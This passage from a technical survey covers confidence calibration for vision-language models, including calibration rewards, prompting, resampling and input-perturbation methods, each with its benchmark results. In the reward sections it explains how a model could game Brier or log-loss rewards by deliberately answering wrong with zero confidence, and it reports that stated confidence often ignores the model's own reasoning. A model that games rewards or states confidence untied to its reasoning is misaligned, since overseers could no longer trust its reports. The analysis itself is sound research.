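The third setting used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same problem as a picture or as text, such as a mathematical function shown as a graph or as a formula. On the mathematics problems, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 0.007 and 0.111. The models answered most of the formula problems correctly, so their high confidence was appropriate. They made more mistakes with the graphs, but their confidence did not fall to match. Across all of IsoBench, o3 was the exception, with a lower ECE for pictures (0.037) than for text (0.081).

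### Rating the image before the answer

Xuan and colleagues propose Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting (VCAP), which tries to make a model take its own view of the image into account. In the first of two rounds, the model describes the image in detail and states its confidence in the description. In the second, with both still in the conversation, it answers the question and states its confidence in the answer. For the banana, a model might describe a dim kitchen with a curved fruit on the counter and rate that description at 60%, which could make it less likely to answer "Yellow, 95%".

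VCAP takes two calls, the same number as Self-Probing. Xuan and colleagues compared VCAP with three other prompts on the image version of IsoBench: a prompt for a single reply with reasoning; Top-K, which asks for several candidate answers with a confidence for each; and self-reflection, a two-round prompt that works like Self-Probing.

| Prompt | ECE, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 72B |
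|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 0.467 | 0.431 | 47.7% | 53.7% |
| Top-K | 0.462 | 0.447 | 49.6% | 51.1% |
| Self-reflection | 0.436 | 0.402 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| VCAP | 0.424 | 0.365 | 49.2% | 57.0% |

VCAP had the lowest overall ECE on both models, but self-reflection had a lower ECE on the games problems with both models and on the algorithm problems with the smaller model. About half of VCAP's improvement over the single reply on the 72B model came from higher accuracy. The average stated confidence fell only from about 97% to 93%, while the model was right 57% of the time, so it was still far too confident even with the better prompt.

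### A reward for honest numbers

A developer who has the model's weights can train it to state more accurate confidence scores. Users of the trained model need only black-box access, because it still writes its confidence as text.

Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stating 100% confidence every time does not lower the reward.

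Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), was designed for text-only models, and later methods for vision-language models build on it. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

A correct answer stated with full confidence earns 1. An incorrect one stated with full confidence earns −1. To see what the reward encourages, suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

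$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be correct. For the half-ripe banana, suppose "yellow" has a 0.6 chance of being right. Stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and stating 0.95 earns about 0.24. Answering "brown", which has a 0.1 chance of being right, and stating 0.1 earns 0.01.

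A Brier penalty without the reward for correctness would be easy to exploit, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues point out that log loss, another standard measure of probability forecasts, fails even with the reward for correctness. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

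On HotpotQA, a set of text questions that require combining several facts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the correctness reward alone had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Training with RLCR improved these to 0.03 and 0.69, with about the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six datasets outside the training data, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from the correctness reward but far worse than its own 0.03 on HotpotQA.

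### VL-Calibration: separate scores for seeing and reasoning

For a question about an image, a single stated confidence mixes two kinds of error. A model can misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reason badly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train the model to rate the two separately. It writes a description of the image, then its reasoning and answer, and finally two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning. After dividing both by 10, the software combines the visual score v and the reasoning score r with the harmonic mean:

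$$c=\frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. If the model rates its view of the banana at 0.2 and its reasoning at 1.0, the harmonic mean is 0.33 and the ordinary average is 0.6. Xiao and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with four ways of combining the scores. The ordinary average gave an ECE of 0.145, the minimum 0.121, the geometric mean 0.107 and the harmonic mean 0.098. They argue that the minimum does worse because only the lower score affects the reward, so the model learns nothing about the other.

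The combined score is straightforward to train because each answer can be labelled right or wrong. The descriptions have no accuracy labels, so Xiao and colleagues estimate a training target for the visual score from two signals.

The first is how much the description depends on the image. They hide a random 80% of the image patches, run the same description through the model again, and measure how far the probabilities of each token change:

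$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid z_{<t},I)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z_{<t},I')\bigr)$$

Here I is the image, I′ is the masked version, $z_{<t}$ is the part of the description before token t, and T is the length of the whole description in tokens. The question is also part of the input. D is close to zero when the image makes little difference, as is the grounding measure G that Ahmed and colleagues define.

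The second signal is the average entropy H of the token probabilities in the description. A model can depend on the image and still waver between "banana" and "plantain", in which case H is high. The two combine into

$$S=\log(D+\epsilon)-\log(H+\epsilon),$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. S is high when the description depends on the image and the model hesitates little over the wording. To get a target between 0 and 1, the method standardises S across the training batch and applies a sigmoid function.

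This target is a rough guide to accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions, S separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Standardising also makes the target relative to the batch, so a description of average certainty always gets 0.5, even if the model describes nearly every image in the batch correctly. A visual score of 0.8 therefore means the description is more certain than most, not that 80% of such descriptions are accurate.

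The full reward adds three terms: correctness with a weight of 1, the Brier penalty on the combined score with a weight of 2, and a squared penalty on the gap between the visual score and its target with a weight of 0.4. When a response does worse than the model's other attempts at the same question, the training update penalises the uncertain words of the description up to 10% more than usual and the certain ones up to 10% less.

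Doubling the Brier penalty weakens the guarantee behind RLCR. The expected reward for an honest combined score becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. On such hard questions, a model could earn more reward by deliberately answering wrong and giving a reasoning score of 0. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the model does not seem to have learned this strategy, but a developer who increases the calibration weight should watch for it.

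Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them mathematical. The averages for Qwen3-VL-4B were as follows.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, with one overall score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Roughly two-thirds of the fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 could have come from better answers alone. Before training, the model stated an average confidence of about 94%. If it had gone on doing so while its accuracy rose to 72.7%, its ECE would have been about 0.21. RLCR, which doesn't treat images specially, reached 0.167. Splitting the score in two made almost no difference by itself (0.164). Giving the visual score its own target lowered the ECE to 0.121, and adding the adjusted penalties on uncertain words lowered it to 0.098.

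The improvement in AUROC is harder to attribute to accuracy. Before training, the stated scores ranked answers barely better than chance. The trained scores also clearly respond to whether an image is present. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, average confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.53 with RLCR and from 0.83 to 0.22 with VL-Calibration, compared with a fall from 0.93 to 0.70 for the untrained model.

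On the 8-billion-parameter version, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 according to the results table, although the paper's text gives the starting value as 0.204. Training took about 240 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 processors for the 4B model and 1,900 for a 30B model. This is far more computing than a prompt requires, but it is feasible for a company that already fine-tunes its own models.

### SAVOR: using a low score to look again

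SAVOR, by Ding and colleagues, trains the model to state one confidence for the whole answer and another for each phrase that someone could check against the image, such as "two bananas" or "on the left". Its reward includes a Brier penalty and a bonus for lower ECE across eight attempts at the same question. The model can also reply "I am not sure", which earns a reward when most of the eight attempts are wrong and a penalty otherwise.

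If the stated confidence is below 0.5, the finished system crops the image to the region that received the most attention and asks the model again. If the second score is also below 0.5, the system declines to answer. Reading the stated score requires only the model's text output, but choosing the crop requires its attention weights, and therefore white-box access. The cropping step ran on 14.2% of questions and increased the average response time by 16.5%.

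SAVOR's results also show that a correctness reward can harm calibration. On the hardest part of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether objects are present in an image, InternVL3-8B had an ECE of 0.175 before training. Reinforcement learning without the calibration reward made the answers more accurate but raised the ECE to 0.272. SAVOR lowered the ECE to 0.085 and raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.864. Removing only the calibration reward from SAVOR raised the ECE to 0.268 and changed accuracy very little.

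### Does the score follow the reasoning?

A confidence score that a model states after several paragraphs of description and reasoning may not be a judgement of those paragraphs, even though it looks like one. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) used three interventions to test whether the score changes when the reasoning does, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B and the version of it that VL-Calibration produces.

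**Swapping.** They replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and left the rest unchanged. They then compared the model's probabilities for each score from 0 to 10 before and after the swap, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The table shows how often the divergence was 0.1 or less, meaning the swap made little difference. The ranges cover four mathematics benchmarks.

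| Replaced part | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The figures for descriptions and reasoning look worse than they are. The instructions for writing the alternatives required a different description that still fit the image, or different reasoning that led to the same answer. A good confidence score should barely change when one sound description replaces another. The answer swaps are stronger evidence of a problem, because two conflicting answers to the same question cannot both be right.

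**Masking.** Yang and colleagues blocked the model from attending to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its written reasoning when it produced the score. Confidence fell slightly as masking increased to 75%, then rose again at 100%, so the model gave about the same score without its reasoning as with it. Confidence rose at 100% possibly because partial masking leaves the model with garbled text, while full masking leaves it with a clean question and answer, much as in Self-Probing.

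They searched the reasoning for signs of doubt such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of responses from Qwen3-VL-4B and 57.2% of those from the version trained with VL-Calibration. They cut the text off just before each sign and again at the end of the sentence that followed, each time asking for the model's confidence in the same final answer. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not fall systematically in either. However, confidence should rise when "wait" introduces a correction that leads to the final answer, as it may in some cases.

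Yang and colleagues use the first two interventions to define the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where "trajectory" means the description, reasoning and answer together. Its two versions both use the expected confidence μ, the average of the possible confidence scores weighted by their probabilities and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

$$\text{TGS-self}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\text{reasoning visible})-\mu(\text{reasoning masked})\bigr]$$

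$$\text{TGS-pair}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\text{good version})-\mu(\text{bad version})\bigr]$$

For TGS-pair, a larger model that had been told the correct answer to each question wrote a good description and line of reasoning. The bad version contains one error, in the description, the reasoning or the answer, and TGS-pair averages the results for the three kinds of error. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and a score that ignores the text gets 0. These are averages over ten benchmarks.

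| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| With VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| With VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training reduced ECE by more than 70% on both models, but neither measure improved. Inserting an error lowered the stated confidence by only five to eight percentage points on average. The negative TGS-self values mean that confidence was slightly higher with the reasoning hidden, although the 4B value is not significantly different from zero.

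A good confidence score can still have a low TGS. A perfect score would be 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one. When the inserted error is in the description or reasoning, the final answer stays correct, so both versions would score 1. The perfect score would therefore have a TGS-self of 0 and a TGS-pair of one-third, all from the pairs with a wrong answer. Some of the inserted errors are also hard to spot. When another vision-language model compared the two versions directly, it picked out the bad one 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

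The criticism is stronger for VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description and so should fall when the description contains a false detail, even if the answer is still right. The score barely changed when Yang and colleagues used it for the pairs with altered descriptions.

A stated confidence score can be well calibrated even if it barely depends on the text it follows, because the model may have learned how often it is right on each kind of question. If it answers 80% of bar-chart questions and 40% of geometry questions correctly, it can state 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second without checking any particular answer. Its ECE would be 0, and its AUROC would be well above 0.5. Because such a score reflects the question more than the answer, it can help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but it is a poor way to find the step where an argument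 went wrong.

Such a score also depends on the mix of questions staying the same. Yang and colleagues tested the 4B models on samples from GQA, the set of questions about everyday scenes, and MM-Vet, which tests a broader range of visual skills. VL-Calibration had a higher ECE than the untrained model on both, at 0.223 against 0.200 on GQA and 0.352 against 0.317 on MM-Vet. On the 8B models, the training lowered ECE on both samples, but AUROC did not improve.

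## Agreement among repeated and altered queries

A model that gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 will answer "yellow" nearly every time, while one that splits its probability between "yellow" and "green" will give both answers. A user with black-box access can therefore estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and measuring how well the answers agree. The score comes from the answers rather than from a confidence number the model writes. Generating ten samples plus the answer shown to the user takes eleven calls, compared with two for Self-Probing.

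### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose a model answers the banana question ten times at a temperature of 1. Six answers mean yellow, three mean green and one means brown.

The simplest score is majority agreement, also called self-consistency, which is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one (0.6 here). Many systems generate the answer they show with a separate low-temperature call. These systems should use the share of samples that match the shown answer, because otherwise they could show "brown" with the 0.6 computed for "yellow".

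Matches are harder to count among sentences than among option letters. Lexical similarity instead averages the word overlap between all pairs of answers. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It gives the contradictory answers "The banana is yellow" and "The banana is green" a score of 0.75, but gives "Yellow" and "It is yellow", which agree, only 0.5.

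Graph-based scores compare meanings instead. A small language model trained for natural language inference (NLI) estimates the probability that one text implies another, and the average of the two directions gives a similarity $s_{ij}$ for each pair of answers. DegMat, a score from Lin, Trivedi and Sun's *Generating with Confidence*, treats the answers as points in a graph and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. The degree of an answer is the sum of its links, $D_{ii}=\sum_j s_{ij}$. For M answers, the formula in Wang and Zhang (2026), *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, amounts to

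$$U_{\text{Deg}}=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(M-D_{ii}).$$

If the similarity is 1 between answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, each of the six "yellow" answers has a degree of 6, each of the three "green" answers has a degree of 3, and the "brown" answer has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so the uncertainty is (100 − 46)/100 = 0.54. Dividing an answer's degree by M gives the confidence in that answer, which is 0.6 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "brown". In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1, so DegMat can reflect partial agreement. A related score, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of the same graph to give a soft count of the different meanings, which is 3 here.

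Semantic entropy also uses the NLI model, to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Yellow with brown spots" implies "yellow", but the reverse is false, so these would form separate groups. The score is the entropy of the group shares:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. This is the text-only version of the score.

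| Ten answers, by group size | Majority agreement | DegMat | EigV | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.69 |
| All different | 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 2.30 |

Majority agreement measures confidence, while the other three scores measure uncertainty, and they can rank answers differently. Majority agreement gives the 6–3–1 split higher confidence than the 5–5 split, but the other three give the 5–5 split lower uncertainty. Majority agreement is the better score here for judging whether "yellow" is right, because "yellow" has six answers out of ten in the first split and only five in the second.

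### What resampling misses

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero even if all ten are wrong. If the photograph shows a green banana and the model answers "yellow" every time, all four scores in the table take their most confident value.

Resampling measures only how concentrated the model's distribution is. For a one-word answer such as "yellow", the share of samples with that answer approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows. A user with grey-box access can read that probability directly, so resampling short answers adds little. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the true probability is 0.6.

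Short answers also make entropy less informative. Seifi and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and found that multiple-choice answers fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. Every question whose samples all fall into one group has an entropy of zero, so no cut-off can separate the right answers to these questions from the wrong ones.

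Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, traced some of these confident errors to the image. They took ambiguous pictures that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and used the model's internals to measure how sharply it had interpreted each one. Resampling gave high entropy when the interpretation was vague but low entropy when it was sharp, even though the answers were wrong in both cases. Slightly altering the image and pooling the answers raised the entropy for sharp interpretations too. In one example, the model repeatedly answered "pouch" for a picture of a bag, and gave "bag" and "pocket" only after the image was altered. Because this test used only wrong answers, it doesn't show whether the entropy of correct answers would rise as much.

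Resampling keeps the input fixed and varies only the random choice of tokens. Altering the query tests whether the answer stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not affect it.

### Rephrasing the question

Neighbourhood consistency, a four-step procedure introduced in *Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024), was an early method of this kind for vision-language models.

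1. **Get an answer.** Put the image and question to the black-box model, which answers "yellow".
2. **Write a new question.** Give the image and the word "yellow" to a smaller model trained to write questions. It might produce "What colour is the fruit on the counter?"
3. **Ask again.** Put the new question to the black-box model with the same image.
4. **Count the matches.** Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to five times in their accuracy analysis, and take the share of replies that are still "yellow".

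The "neighbourhood" is the set of inputs close to the original in the model's internal representation. A black-box user cannot access that representation, so the method uses rephrased questions in place of nearby inputs. It needs only text output from the model under test, and no answers marked right or wrong. However, Khan and Fu had to train the question writer, a model with fewer than 700 million parameters, on a public set of image questions.

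Khan and Fu found that more consistent answers were more often correct on familiar questions, questions that require outside knowledge, and questions written to fool models, though the link was weakest for the last group. The model's own confidence worked well only on the familiar questions. On the other two sets, about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after they rejected the least confident half. The models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

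Many of the generated questions were not true rephrasings. Given the answer "yellow", the question-generation model might ask about the kitchen wall even if the original question was about something else. The score still helped identify errors, so the method can work with some bad rephrasings. A current language model can reword the original question directly, so a specially trained question-generation model is unnecessary. Prompt Ensembles, a grey-box method, also rewords the question this way.

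Agreement across reworded prompts can also help someone choose which kind of image to give a model. In *How to Determine the Preferred Image Distribution of a Black-Box Vision-Language Model?*, Asgari Taghanaki, Lambourne and Mongkhounsavath (2024) gave GPT-4o three wordings of a request to explain each of 25 mechanical parts, shown in different kinds of rendering. Because a model can repeat the same wrong explanation, they also had a mechanical expert rate the explanations. A mix of views produced the most consistent explanations and the highest ratings.

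### Altering the image as well

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) alters both the image and the question in several ways that keep the original meaning, collects an answer to each version, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It needs only text from the model under test, plus tools to alter the inputs and group the answers. Across ten models and four benchmarks, it detected hallucinations better than the earlier methods it was compared with. In the later comparison by Seifi and colleagues, however, it and ordinary semantic entropy both had an average AUROC of 0.71 with ten samples each.

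Ta and colleagues suggest this may happen because the wording of the question influences the answers more than the image does when both change. They combined several wordings of each question with several altered images, tested every combination, and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated the share of each group that came from its most common wording and the share that came from its most common image version. The wording and image shares averaged 54% and 39% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 37% and 35% for Gemma 3. These shares depend on how many wordings and images the test uses. If all the answers fall into one group, four wordings and eight images would give shares of 25% and 12.5% even if neither input mattered.

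Khan and Fu's results show that a score that mostly reflects wording can still predict errors, but such a score is a poor guide to whether a better photograph would help. Ta and colleagues address this by keeping the question fixed and altering only the image. To compute their score, visual semantic entropy, they group the answers, pick one representative from each group, and average the distances between representatives, weighted by group size. Grouping prevents different wordings of the same answer from adding to the uncertainty. They report that the score was more reliable than earlier methods across five models and five benchmarks.

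### Alterations that should change the answer

None of these methods can detect a model that ignores part of its input, because the model's answer stays the same whatever the alteration. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, address this by adding alterations that should change the answer.

Suppose the question is "Is the cup to the left of the banana?" and the model answers "yes". FESTA first creates equivalent inputs, which should leave the answer as it is. It combines reworded questions with versions of the image in greyscale, with added noise or with mild blur. It then creates complementary inputs, which should reverse the answer, for example by replacing "left" with "right". Let a be the share of equivalent inputs that still produce "yes", and b the share of complementary inputs that produce something else. The uncertainty is

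$$U=-\ln a-\ln b.$$

A model that always answers "yes" to the equivalent inputs has a = 1, so the first term is 0 and the model looks certain. If it also answers "yes" to 80% of the complementary inputs, b is 0.2 and U is 1.61. If it instead answers "no" to 90% of them, b is 0.9 and U is 0.11.

FESTA needs only text access. Bhattacharya and colleagues tried 8 to 112 altered inputs per question and found that 16 were enough for a robust estimate on image tasks. They tested five models on questions about the positions of objects, each with two possible answers. FESTA's average AUROC was 0.86 and 0.88 on the two datasets. Taking the entropy of the answers to harmlessly altered images and questions gave 0.69 and 0.62. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the complementary inputs, although FESTA also scores the equivalent inputs differently.

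The datasets were small, with 143 and 100 questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the second set correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on about five wrong answers. FESTA also cannot detect a model that consistently confuses left and right, because such a model would change its answer whenever it should but be wrong every time.

Removing the evidence is another alteration that should matter. *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests this in three steps.

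1. **Remove the evidence.** Edit out the part of the image that bears on the question, such as the banana.
2. **Run the model twice.** Use the original image and the edited one, with the same question.
3. **Compare the distributions.** If the token probabilities barely change, treat the answer as unreliable.

The method needs token probabilities, so it requires grey-box access, although the paper groups it with "probability-based black-box" methods. A black-box user could only count how often the text answer changes, which is a coarser signal. On a difficult version of OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the method worked about as well as the best existing probability-based methods on four models, even when it used only the first token. It will wrongly flag some correct answers that do not depend on the image, such as "yellow" for most bananas.

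### Choosing an alteration

Whether an alteration should change the answer depends on the question. In the table, the correct answer to the question about the cup is "yes".

| Alteration | "What colour is the banana?" | "Is the cup to the left of the banana?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | Same answer | Same answer |
| Blur slightly | Same answer | Same answer |
| Convert to greyscale | Invalid, because the colour is gone | Same answer |
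| Mirror the image left to right | Same answer | Should become "no" |
| Replace "left" with "right" | Does not apply | Should become "no" |
| Cover the banana | The image no longer shows the answer | The image no longer shows the answer |

A badly chosen alteration makes the score meaningless. If a developer converts images to greyscale for questions about colour, a model that correctly answered "yellow" may switch to "grey", which gives its correct answer a low score. An alteration that is too weak, such as brightening the image by 1%, will rarely change any answer, so both right and wrong answers get a score near 1.

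A question and its complement can have the same correct answer. If the cup is directly behind the banana, "no" is correct whether the question asks about left or right, but FESTA would treat the repeated "no" as a sign that the model ignored the question. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoid words such as "not" in complementary questions because models can mishandle negation. They generated the altered inputs with some human supervision.

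Khan and Fu's method still worked when many of the rephrasings were bad, but errors that consistently affect one type of question do more harm than occasional errors spread across all types. A developer can check for consistent errors by having a person answer a sample of altered inputs for each question type and dropping any alteration that does not have the expected effect.

The effect of an alteration also has to exceed sampling noise, since two sets of answers to the same question will differ somewhat. Wang and colleagues tested lexical similarity, DegMat and a related score, LUQ, on inputs altered to increase uncertainty. They compared the resulting rise in uncertainty with the difference between two sets of ten answers to the unaltered input. The rise exceeded this noise in 112 of 168 settings with altered images and in 61 or 62 of 120 with altered text, depending on which set served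 as the baseline. For mismatches between image and text, it did so in only 10 to 14 of 40.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer can match repeated answers to the same query on most points and still contain one false detail. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents TACO, a four-step method that checks each claim separately.

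1. **Split the answer.** A language model turns the answer into yes-or-no questions about single facts, such as "Is there a cup?" and "Is the cup red?"
2. **Reword each question.** The language model writes several versions of each one.
3. **Ask and score.** The vision-language model answers every version with the image. The majority answer becomes the verdict on that fact, and the level of agreement becomes its confidence.
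4. **Rewrite the answer.** The language model corrects the original answer to match the verdicts, without seeing the image.

Liu and colleagues reword the questions because resampling a yes-or-no question produces too little variety. The black-box version of the score is the share of replies that match the majority. The grey-box version weights each matching reply by its token probability. If four of five replies are "yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the black-box score is 0.8 and the grey-box score is 3.2/5 = 0.64. Because every reply is "yes" or "no", the black-box score cannot fall below 0.5, which represents maximum doubt.

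Most of TACO's results measure accuracy after correction, which is only indirect evidence about the confidence scores. On the hardest part of POPE, the object-presence benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 79.6% to 83.5% with text access and 84.9% with token probabilities. The stronger CogVLM2 improved by less than one percentage point there, and on the easiest part its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 86.8% and 87.4%, respectively. Rewording a question also can't expose a model that answers "yes" to every version of it.

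### Evidence from text-only questions

Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on four language models, using text-only questions. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, three open-ended and one multiple-choice. Methods that resampled used five samples per question. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods.

| Method | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.72 | 0.76 |
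| Stated confidences for several candidates, one reply | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| The same, averaged over five replies | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| DegMat | 0.78 | – |
| SPUQ (reworded questions) | 0.78 | – |
| SteerConf (stated confidence and agreement) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| T3 (an argument for every option, then joint rating) | – | 0.86 |

On open-ended questions, the eleven methods that measure variation among sampled answers all had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78. The better ones mostly used an NLI model instead of comparing the answers' embeddings, which can be similar even when the answers give different dates or names. More samples generally improved these methods. Rewording the question gave no clear advantage over resampling, but SPUQ, which rewords the question, also compares answers by their embeddings, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

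Several of the best results came from combining agreement with stated confidence. SteerConf asks for an answer and a confidence under prompts that encourage different degrees of caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how steady that confidence is and by the share of answers that agree. DiNCo, which reached 0.82 on open-ended questions, also asks the model to state its confidence in conflicting answers. If the model states 90% for "yellow" and 90% for "green", the confidence in "yellow" drops to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. DiNCo then averages this value with the agreement among samples.

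Semantic entropy did poorly on multiple-choice questions in the text tests, which fits Seifi and colleagues' finding that vision-language models' answers to such questions fell into few groups. The other methods may rank differently on vision-language models, because the text tests don't measure whether an answer depends on an image.

### Training a small model on several signals

SteerConf and DiNCo combine signals with fixed formulas. A developer who has answers marked right or wrong can learn the combination instead. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, did this for text-only questions. They argue that the labels take little extra work, because a developer needs a labelled test set before deployment anyway.

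1. **Split the labelled questions.** One part trains the classifier and another serves as a reference set.
2. **Compute existing scores.** For each training question, calculate semantic entropy and two graph-based scores from 20 samples.
3. **Look up similar questions.** Find the 20 reference questions whose embeddings are closest, and record how similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly.
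4. **Train a classifier.** Fit a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether the answer is correct. Keep the one with the higher AUROC.

Once the samples exist, the trained classifier adds negligible computation per question. It had a higher AUROC than both stated confidence and the best sampling score in 11 of 12 combinations of three GPT-4.1 models and four datasets. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.782, compared with 0.632 for stated confidence and 0.769 for sampling.

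Most of the improvement over stated confidence came from the samples. Combining stated confidence with the similar questions required no resampling but raised AUROC by only about 0.015 on average over stated confidence alone. Adding the sampling scores increased the gain to about 0.07.

The classifier's calibration error (ECE) was between 0.007 and 0.040, while that of the raw stated confidence was as high as 0.330. Rescaling the stated confidence with a single fitted number was enough to match or improve on the classifier's ECE in six of the 12 cases, but it did much worse in some others, such as GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.183 against the classifier's 0.040.

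The same design should work for questions about images with some changes, although these experiments did not test it on them. The lookup would have to compare images as well as questions, because the same question, such as "What colour is the banana?", can be asked about many photographs. A developer could also add the share of answers that stay the same when the image is slightly blurred and the share that change when the question is reversed. The classifier would need retraining for a new task, since Mbacke and colleagues trained a separate one for each dataset. The reference set must also contain questions similar to those users will ask.

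## Token probabilities and the P(True) question

With grey-box access, the token probability of a one-word answer such as "yellow" can be used directly as its confidence score. A longer answer has several token probabilities, which an estimator has to combine.

### Turning several probabilities into one score

Suppose the model describes the half-ripe banana as "Mostly yellow", with a probability of 0.9 for "Mostly" and 0.5 for "yellow". Sequence probability multiplies the two, which gives 0.45. The length-normalized version takes their geometric mean. For T tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, this is

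$$c=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Bigr),$$

which gives √0.45, or about 0.67. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this number, 1.49 here. It means that the model was about as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 1.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means higher confidence, so perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean.

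Mean token entropy uses the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose as well:

$$\bar H=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)\Bigr],$$

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. If only one other token is possible at each step, the two entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, and their mean is 0.51. If ten tokens share the other 0.5 equally at the second step, the mean rises to 1.08, although the probability of "Mostly yellow" is still 0.45. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens allows only an approximation of this score.

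The scores can differ on which answer is safer. Suppose that for another photograph the model answers "Yellow", a single token with a probability of 0.6. The entropies in the table assume one alternative at each step.

| Score | "Mostly yellow" (0.9, 0.5) | "Yellow" (0.6) | Answer with more confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.60 | "Yellow" |
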